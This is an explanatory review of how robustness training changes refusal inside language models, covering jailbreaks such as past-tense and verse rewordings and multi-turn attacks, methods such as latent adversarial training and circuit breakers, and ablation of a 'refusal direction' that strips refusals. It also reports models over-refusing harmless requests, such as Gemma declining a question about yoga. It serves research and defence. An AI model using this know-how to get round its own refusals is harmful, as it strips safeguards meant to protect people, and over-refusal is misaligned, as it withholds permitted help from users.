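# Internal changes produced by robustness training in language models

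## How models are trained to resist attacks, and how researchers look inside them

Robustness training is a kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that aims to make a language model keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get around its refusals. Developers already train chat models to refuse such requests, and this mostly works when the requests are direct. In 2024, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, would refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but would explain it when asked how people made them in the past. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested this change of tense on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o fulfilled one of the 100 in the present tense, and 88 when the experimenters tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each, with GPT-4 judging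 the responses.

Researchers call such a rewriting a jailbreak. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define it as a transformation that turns a prompt the model would refuse into one whose answer fulfils the original intent. Models newer than GPT-4o still have this weakness. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, used a program to rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as verse and gave them to 25 models from that year. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43% overall, but the increase varied widely by developer: from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. Output figures cannot explain this variation. A model that refuses these poems may recognize the harmful request, or it may simply refuse prompts that look odd. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell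 which is happening.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of Meta's Llama models, "Colosseum" splits into four tokens, according to the lay account by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and then processes these vectors in a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small model often used in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

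A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, so that each token position carries a running total from the first layer to the last. This running total is the residual stream. Writing h for the vector at one position, a for what the layer's attention heads add and m for what its MLP block adds, layer l does this:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's vector. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms the vector at each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

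Every attention head and MLP block reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which these components pass information across layers and positions. Many of the experiments measure the stream for this reason. If a late layer acts on the harmfulness of a request, some information about that harmfulness must have reached it through the stream.

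After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. In a chat model, software wraps the user's request in a template that puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply. At the last of these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. Researchers usually record the activations (the values of the stream at a given layer and position) at or near this token because they assume that the choice between refusing and complying is already detectable there.

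### What the training disturbs and what it rewards

Most robustness training descends from adversarial training, a method that came from image classification. It has an inner step and an outer step. The inner step looks for a disturbance δ, within some allowed limit, that makes the model do as badly as possible on an example x. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives the right output y in spite of δ:

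min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model, L is the loss (a number that is high when the output is wrong), and E is the average over the training examples. Training a model to refuse usually involves a more specific version of this method. The inner step searches for a disturbance that makes one particular harmful reply likely. The outer step then raises the probability of a refusal under that disturbance (the "toward" loss) and lowers the probability of the harmful reply (the "away" loss). The methods differ mainly in where they apply δ.

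R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) puts the attack in the prompt text. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and used a search algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to keep editing their tokens against the model as it changed. The training rewards a fixed refusal sentence, penalises the harmful reply the attack aimed for, and mixes in ordinary conversation to keep the model useful. The pool carries over from one training step to the next because GCG needed about 20 minutes to build a single attack on a model of 7 billion parameters.

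Adversarial training on embeddings avoids that search. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) slightly changed the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before they reached the first layer. They trained the model with the same toward and away losses, plus a reward for ordinary helpful answers. The changed vectors don't correspond to any text that someone could type, but finding them takes little computation, and the training used about 1/299 as much computation as R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this training also helped against typed attacks, which is not an obvious result. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for it, worked out for a simplified transformer. *MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack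 in one training run.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the disturbance deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use an inner step that adds a bounded vector to the residual stream at the prompt's token positions, in four layers spread through the network, and an outer step that trains the model to refuse under those conditions. They hypothesised that deeper activations represent more abstract features, so training against disturbances there might remove the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress it. Their jailbreak-resistant models combined LAT with embedding attacks, so anything found inside those models should be attributed to the combination. In a study of text classifiers, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank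 Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that eight inner steps account for roughly two-thirds of LAT's computation.

Circuit breakers are trained without an attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran harmful text through both the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original, and penalised similarity between the two sets of activations until they were at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Neither loss rewards refusal as such, so the model may produce incoherent text instead. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues often removed the harmful request from the training example and kept only the harmful reply, which ties the change more to producing harmful text than to reading a harmful prompt.

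The fifth method, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), calculates the disturbance instead of searching for it, using a quantity that needs to be defined first.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected the activations of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For a given layer and token position they averaged each group and subtracted:

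r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

The result is a vector that points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. Repeating this for every layer and every template token after the instruction gives many candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested these on further prompts. As each model's refusal direction, they chose the vector that best suppressed refusals when removed and best produced them when added, with little other change to the model.

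Removing it is called ablation. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀh is then a single number, the amount of h that lies along the refusal direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

h' = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. If activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful prompt with activation h = (5, 5), the amount along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), which leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The amount of h' along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of h at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every position so that no later component could add the direction back.

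When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r to a model's activations had the opposite effect, causing it to refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A difference of means captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, a weakness that these interventions only partly fix. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones not only in harmfulness but also in whether the model refuses them, and usually in topic and style, because the two sets come from different collections. There may also be more than one such vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) works with 11 refusal directions in a single Gemma model.

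Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates attacks by ablating the refusal direction during training. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared harmful prompts with jailbreak versions of the same prompts and found that four quite different attacks all shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. ReFAT recomputes this direction from fresh samples of prompts as training goes on. It ablates the direction while the model processes harmful requests and still rewards refusal, so the model has to detect harm in some other way.

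ReFAT's ablation differs slightly from the formula above. In the two-number example, the average harmless prompt sits at 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along r̂, so setting the amount to zero pushes an activation past where harmless prompts normally lie. Yu and colleagues saw performance suffer when they tried this early on. Their version adds the harmless average along r̂ back, which turns (0.8, −0.6) into (1.64, 0.52). Ablation results from different papers therefore do not always come from the same operation.

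### Reading activations and changing them

To study what training changes in a model, researchers often either read its activations without altering them or alter the activations and observe the output.

A probe is a reading method that uses a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in h with a threshold. Researchers fit it to activations with known labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and then test it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that a simple rule can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also score well by detecting topic or phrasing that correlates with the label.

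Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second, similar prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completing a sentence about the Colosseum's city answers "Rome". Copying in a middle-layer activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, at the right token, changes the answer to "Paris". To study refusal, the researcher might use a plain harmful request and its jailbreak version, and look for the activation from the plain run that restores the refusal.

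The results of activation patching depend on the direction of copying. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish patching that restores a behaviour, which shows that a component is sufficient for it, from patching that breaks a behaviour, which shows that a component is necessary. If either of two attention heads can trigger a refusal, the model will still refuse when only one is knocked out, so a researcher who tests them this way would conclude that neither matters. Restoring each head separately in a jailbroken run would show that both do. Real models contain such arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active when another head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If robustness training adds such backups, experiments that remove one component at a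 time will underestimate the importance of every component involved.

Another approach, model diffing, compares a model's internals before and after training. What it can find depends on how training changed the weights. Many robustness methods, including circuit breakers and Xhonneux and colleagues' training against embedding attacks, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%. The correction can write to the stream in at most 16 independent directions per matrix, which makes the change easier to inspect. However, a small change in weights can have large effects because every later layer processes what it adds.

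### Measuring resistance

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at a harmful behaviour y,

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply and c is a judge, nowadays usually another language model, that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Mazeika and colleagues published the HarmBench benchmark together with R2D2. It includes 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a trained judge. The judge counts any clear attempt at a behaviour as a successful attack, even if the attempt is incompetent, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it is weak. HarmBench also fixes reply length at 512 tokens, because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under older scoring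 methods.

Other choices change the ASR just as much. The 88% ASR for past-tense requests to GPT-4o falls to 65% with a different judge, and to 57% with the original judge but one rewording per request instead of 20. ASRs from different papers are therefore seldom comparable. A more important objection here, from Xu and colleagues, is that two attacks with similar ASRs may exploit entirely different weaknesses and would then need different defences.

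A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this excessive refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With the system prompt that Meta first shipped, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to particular words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses the test to distinguish calibrated refusal from blanket refusal. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the ordinary text whose activations their training preserves, so a good XSTest score for those models partly reflects performance on training data.

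Attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal need to be interpreted together. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals. When these examples made up 5% of the training data, the ASR of the past-tense attack fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests on neighbouring topics rose from 3% to 22%. The model may have learned that a historical framing does not make a request safe, or it may have learned to refuse past-tense requests more often regardless of their content. These two figures don't show which explanation is correct.

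The last distinction is between adaptive attacks, which the tester generates afresh against the model under test, and replayed attacks, which reuse prompts that worked on another model or at an earlier stage of training. Replaying prompts takes less work but can badly mislead. In the same past-tense study, GCG attacks built against an older open model, Vicuna, succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while simple rewordings succeeded on 65% by the same judge. Anyone who had tested only the replayed attacks would have called GPT-4o robust. Studies that follow a model through robustness training with a fixed set of attack prompts have the same problem, because a falling ASR may mean that the model has become harder to attack, or only that those prompts no longer work.

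## What could have changed inside a model that resists more attacks

Suppose a model's attack success rate (ASR) falls after robustness training and stays low when testers build new attacks against the trained model. At least six changes inside the model could produce this result. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) list three possibilities in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*: a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests, broader refusal, or a refusal mechanism that has moved within the model's representations. It matters which change occurred because each leaves different attacks open, and some make the model less useful for harmless requests.

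The six explanations can also be true at the same time. A model could learn a sharper distinction for some requests and a shortcut for others, so most evidence is about how much each change contributes.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is that training separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more sharply. Refusal still depends on the same direction as before, but harmful prompts now lie further along it, so an attack that used to push them over the boundary falls short. If this is right, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts should be wider along a direction that controls refusal, ablating that direction should restore compliance, and stronger versions of the old attacks should still work. The gap has to be measured relative to the size of the activations. If training doubled every number in the residual stream, the gap would double, but so would the shift that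 an attack causes, and the model would be no safer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares refusal directions across models and accounts for this by dividing the difference in means at each layer by the average length of the activations there. An unchanged gap on such a scale would count against sharper separation, as would refusals that survive the ablation.

Redundancy would mean that the model can reach a refusal in more than one way, so that blocking one way leaves the others working. In the test set out by Lan and colleagues, the model must still refuse harmful requests and remain useful for harmless ones after the experimenter removes one direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build in redundancy through training. Their method repeatedly finds a refusal direction, ablates it together with all those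 found earlier, and rewards the model for refusing anyway. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten resulting directions raised the ASR from 0% to only 1%. In a variant whose training ablated just the newest direction each time, the same test raised it to 97%. Both models had several directions that made them refuse harmless requests when added, so counting such directions would not have distinguished the models. A model is not redundant if ablating one direction or component makes it comply again. The attacks that still work on a redundant model should be those that suppress every route to refusal at once.

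Training may instead have built a new refusal circuit, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the subgraph of attention heads and MLP blocks that implements refusal. Activation patching could provide evidence for this if some heads or blocks restore refusal in the trained model but not in the original, and disabling them brings the old vulnerability back. If the same components implement refusal before and after training, only with larger effects, then training has strengthened the old circuit. Attacks tuned to the old circuit should fail against a new one, but attacks optimised against the trained model may succeed by suppressing its new components. This explanation covers where the model computes a refusal but not what triggers it, which could be harmful content or odd punctuation.

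Training may also make harmful replies break down into nonsense, as circuit breakers do. Incoherent replies under attack would support this explanation, especially if the activations depart from the original model's when the harmful text begins. Coherent refusals from the first word would count against it. Distinguishing incoherent replies from refusals requires separate scores for refusal and harm. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a classifier of explicit refusals with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on about 11% of the responses, and in 92% of those cases Llama Guard rated the reply safe but the classifier found no explicit refusal.

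If training has only disrupted some harmful output, an attack that reaches such output through activations the training left unchanged should still work. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this prediction in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts against a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the training had not covered. The two studies used different goals and judges, so the gap is only approximate.

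A shortcut is a rule keyed to an attack artifact, such as a phrase that is common in attack data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, give a condition under which training could produce one. Let z be the label of a training example (benign or attack) and φ(x) a surface feature of the prompt x. The danger arises when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

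where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The model can then do well on its training data by reading the surface feature and ignoring the intent. Li and colleagues studied defences against prompt injection, a neighbouring problem in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model is working on. Their test uses three versions of a harmless prompt: the original, one with an inserted word that is common in attacks, and one with an inserted technical word of similar length and grammatical type. A shortcut should raise refusals only for the version with the attack word. In the worst case they found, one such word raised false refusals by 50%, while matched control words had no such effect.

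If a model relies on a shortcut, attacks without the artifact should still work. A shortcut is unlikely if the model still refuses attacks after the artifact is removed and answers harmless prompts that contain it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports results that fit the shortcut prediction, from tests of Meta SecAlign, another defence against prompt injection. The defended model caught 97.2% of attacks in a category that contains trigger words, but 53.4% of direct requests without such words succeeded. The two categories also differ in other ways, so the trigger words may not explain the gap.

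Finally, the model may have moved towards blanket refusal, turning down more requests of every kind. A rise in refusals of harmless prompts would support this explanation, and an unchanged rate would refute it. Coalson and Hong's comparison of defences includes a Llama-2 7B model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). Six attacks succeeded on this model 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 14.2% for the original model, but it answered only 10% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 72% for the original. It still answered 87% of ordinary instructions, so the harmless prompts it refused were mostly ones that resemble harmful requests. Blanket refusal leaves few attacks open, because an attack must make a harmful request look more innocent than the harmless ones the model refuses.

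### A worked example

A small numerical example can illustrate four of these explanations. The first coordinate of the activation is 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Model A, which has had no robustness training, refuses when this coordinate exceeds 2. An attack lowers the coordinate by 3, so a harmful prompt ends up at 1 and Model A complies. The attack prompt also contains an artifact, such as a stock phrase, that does not affect the coordinate.

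Models B to E are four possible results of robustness training. Model B moves harmful prompts to 8. Model C adds a second coordinate, also 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and refuses when the sum of the two coordinates exceeds 2. Model D lowers A's threshold to −1. Model E keeps A's rule but also refuses whenever the artifact is present.

| Model | Value under attack | Refuses above | Result |
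|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | Complies |
| B | 8 − 3 = 5 | 2 | Refuses |
| C | (4 − 3) + 4 = 5 | 2 | Refuses |
| D | 4 − 3 = 1 | −1 | Refuses |
| E | 4 − 3 = 1, with artifact | 2, or if artifact present | Refuses |

This attack has an ASR of 100% on A and 0% on the other four. Four more tests distinguish them. One ablates the first coordinate (sets it to 0) on a plain harmful prompt. Another repeats the attack without the artifact. The last two use harmless prompts, one with the artifact and one without.

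| Model | Harmful, first coordinate ablated | Harmful, attack without artifact | Harmless | Harmless with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complies | Complies | Answers | Answers |
| B | Complies | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| C | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| D | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| E | Complies | Complies | Answers | Refuses |

No single test identifies all the models. Ablation gives the same result for model C, which is redundant, and model D, which refuses everything in the table. Only the harmless prompts distinguish them, so the test for redundancy needs its second part. Models B and E both comply after ablation, but the attack without the artifact distinguishes them.

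The example also shows that a model that survives an ablation can be easier to attack than one that does not. Both B and C withstand any attack that lowers only the first coordinate by less than 6. But an attacker who can change both coordinates of C needs to lower each by only 3, which brings the sum to 2. That change has length √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so C is easier to attack than B even though only C survives the ablation. If C instead refused whenever either coordinate exceeded 2, changing one coordinate alone could not stop it from refusing, but lowering both by 2 would. Redundancy protects a model against attacks that suppress one route to refusal, and its value depends on how hard it is to suppress several together.

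This example can't represent new circuits or disrupted output, because it leaves out the components that compute the coordinates and the text that follows the decision. Model C's second coordinate could come from a new circuit, or it could already have existed in A without A's rule using it.

### Why a probe cannot show that the model uses what it finds

If A did have that second coordinate, a probe trained on it would separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, as it would in C. The attack would still succeed against A, because A's decision depends only on the first coordinate. Probe accuracy therefore can't show whether a model uses information about harm in its decision or merely contains it.

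Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features that a truthfulness probe reads differ from those that affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into many separate features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common. Ablating 16 features from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

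The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Features from both lists then flipped 12% of answers, and the probe's own features flipped 8.5%. So the features that a probe relies on may have some influence on the model, but their weight in the probe is a poor guide to how much influence they have. The experiment concerned truth and a one-word answer, so the result might not hold for refusal.

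A model can also use information that a probe can't easily read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but these activations no longer affected the answer. A low probe score after robustness training therefore does not show that the model has stopped using the information.

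Probe accuracy may reveal little about robustness. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from benign replies in single-turn conversations. Accuracy was 0.997 for the original Llama-3-8B and 0.999 for the version with circuit breakers, although the two models differ greatly in how well they resist single-turn attacks. Because accuracy was already near its maximum for the original model, the probes could hardly have detected an improvement.

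The same probes classified much of the harmful text from successful multi-turn attacks as benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the conversation keeps the model's representations in a region that the model treats as benign. The probes may instead have learned something specific to single-turn examples and missed a signal of harm that was still there. Changing the activations and checking whether the model then refuses would help decide between these explanations.

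### When an ablation breaks the model

An ablation test can mislead when zero is an unusual value along the ablated direction, which is also why Yu and colleagues adjusted the ablation in ReFAT. In the worked example, harmless prompts sit at 0. Suppose instead that harmless prompts sit at −10 and harmful ones at −6, and that the model refuses above −8. Setting the coordinate to 0 now makes the model refuse every prompt. Anyone who tested only harmful prompts would see that the model still refused and conclude that refusal was redundant, even though the model has only one coordinate and one rule.

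Real models show related problems. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ablated refusal directions after the last layer of eight models, where activations tend to cluster far from zero. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. When they removed the part of the direction shared with the average harmless activation and ablated what was left, the share fell to 19%. Most of the model's apparent resilience therefore came from a poorly chosen direction. Dang and Ngo's explanation strictly applies only to the last layer, so it may not carry over to ablations at every layer, such as those by Arditi and colleagues.

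The system prompt can also change the result. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B so that no component could write along the refusal direction, which is equivalent to ablating it everywhere. The edited model had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. The result with the prompt suggests that refusal has substantial support outside the direction, but the result without it suggests that refusal has little.

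An ablation can also damage the model so badly that its output is poor evidence about refusal. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, Gemma-2-9B produced repetitive text on half of the prompts. The HarmBench judge classified 1.7% of this text as harmful and Llama Guard classified 98.3% as harmful, so the ablation appears to have either left the model safe or removed its safety entirely, depending on the judge. Lan and colleagues found an early R2D2 checkpoint whose ASR stayed at zero after an ablation, but only because its answers had become empty or nonsensical, even to benign requests.

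An intervention can leave the model's output fluent and still be misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This may be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that are idle in normal use. The intervention then changes the output as expected and seems to confirm a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Two existing methods are meant to keep the value that replaces an activation realistic. One takes it from the model's activations on another input, and the other searches for the value that distorts the model least.

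Some simple checks can catch the worst errors. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a changed answer only if the model's output was still a valid "True" or "False". The checks on activation patching in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* include copying a model's own activation back into place, which should change nothing, and copying one from an unrelated benign prompt, which should not restore refusal. For a model that has had robustness training, the experimenter should also give the ablated model harmless requests. If it still refuses harmful requests but can no longer answer harmless ones, it has not passed the test for redundancy.

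### Comparing with the right control

Researchers can measure an internal change reliably and still attribute it to the wrong part of the training. Robustness training usually combines attacks with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests, refusals and helpful conversation, so comparing the finished model with the original measures their combined effect. Isolating the effect of the attacks requires a control model trained on the same prompts and replies, for the same number of steps and with the same settings, but without the attacks. For LAT, that means running the outer step without perturbing the activations. For refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), it means training on the same refusals without ablating the refusal direction.

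In the worked example, suppose that ordinary training on refusals moves harmful prompts from 4 to 6, and that adding attacks to the training moves them to 8. The control shows that half of the total increase of 4 comes from ordinary fine-tuning, whereas we would attribute all of it to the attacks if we compared only B with A. The attacks were also unnecessary for resisting this particular jailbreak, because 6 − 3 = 3 is already above the threshold of 2.

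Published comparisons often match only some of these conditions. Lan and colleagues train their control model on the same ordinary conversations as R2D2 but none of its harmful prompts, so the difference between the two models combines the effects of learning to refuse and training under attack. Nguyen and colleagues apply three kinds of safety training to the same base models with matched settings, but one kind uses 11,179 prompts and the others use 20,000. A suitable control also helps expose false differences created by comparison tools such as crosscoders, which fit one set of features to two models at once.

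The source of the training replies can matter too. When Coalson and Hong replaced the model's own replies with replies from fixed datasets, the trained Gemma-2-2B had a higher ASR and answered fewer harmless requests. They suspect that the model learned stylistic features of the fixed replies. Their comparison of the two ablation schemes comes closer to the ideal control. Both versions train the model to refuse under ablation, and the main difference is whether each round removes all the earlier refusal directions or only the newest one. The contrast between 1% and 97% after ablation is therefore good evidence that removing the earlier directions during training changed how the model refuses. It does not establish full redundancy, because a low ASR does not show whether the model could still answer harmless requests with all ten directions removed.

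## What ordinary safety training changes

Most models that undergo robustness training can already refuse plain harmful requests, an ability they acquire in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations teaches it to follow instructions, and later stages usually train it on comparisons between better and worse replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) evaluates checkpoints of several model families by stage and finds that the base models almost never refuse, while the instruction-tuned ones refuse reliably. A robustness-trained model inherits the changes from these stages, so we can credit robustness training only with further changes.

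### The refusal direction in base models

In 2024, the evidence suggested that safety training mostly reuses something the base model already has. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of chat models and measured how closely the activations of four corresponding base models pointed the same way. Their measure was cosine similarity,

cos(h, r) = hᵀr / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In all four base models, harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones. But Arditi and colleagues only read these activations and did not change them, so, as with a probe, the base models might contain the distinction without using it.

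In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted the replies that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rates above 88%, and ablating it nearly eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

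The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, did not fit this account, because ablation failed to stop the base model's refusals. In its chat version, Vicuna, ablation stopped refusals when the direction came from Vicuna but not when it came from the base model. LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, whereas the pretraining text of Qwen and Gemma may include refusals written by ChatGPT. The "existing" mechanism in the newer models could come from another company's safety training. LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which might instead explain the difference.

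The 48% refusal rate is much higher than the near-zero rates in *How I Aligned Your Model*, possibly because base models are very sensitive to how a prompt is written. In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare template. When the prompt began with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, often by replying that it did not understand.

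Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base model to chat model. They extracted a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B at three stages (base, SFT and final Instruct) and applied each to the Instruct model, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Direction applied to the Instruct model | Harmful prompts refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
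|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the directions from the two later models was very low. This is probably not a failure of the method, because when Du and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a truthfulness direction, the base model's version steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own. The base refusal direction still carries over in part, since adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

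Du and colleagues also report limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues found reuse. These results can both hold. Suppose that in a base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along the axis that controls refusal in the chat model, and by 10 along another axis, such as topic. The chat model's direction, (1, 0), still separates the base model's prompts. But the base model's difference of means is (2, 10), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the chat direction, so adding it to the chat model mostly shifts activations along the other axis. If real models work this way, the base model already has the information about harm, and safety training makes that information affect refusal much more.

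A study of one small model suggests how training might do this. In the base version of OLMo-2 1B, the refusal direction had a negligible effect, and after SFT it worked. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the direction partly to the first word of the training refusals. If the desired reply starts with token t, the loss on that token is −log p(t), and its gradient with respect to the last-layer activation is

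g = Wp − w_t

Here w_t is the model's output vector for token t, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by each token's current probability. Training steps push activations against the gradient, towards w_t. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt in nearly the same direction, whatever harm the prompt asks for.

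Labunets uses stable rank to measure how far such pushes spread out. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value, and it equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line. For the opening tokens, it is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. A single opening gives a stable rank of 1, and four equally common openings give 4. In fine-tuning experiments, when openings were more varied, stable ranks inside the model were higher and ablating a single direction was less effective at removing refusals. The pushes only partly matched the finished refusal direction. Still, developers' habit of opening refusals the same way may be one reason a single direction controls so much of refusal in ordinary chat models.

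### How a small change in weights separates unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language to study safety training under controlled conditions. Each input combines a task with some text to perform it on. An English equivalent would pair the task "design" with the text "bicycle" or "bomb". Whether a request is safe depends on both parts, since designing a bomb is harmful but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not.

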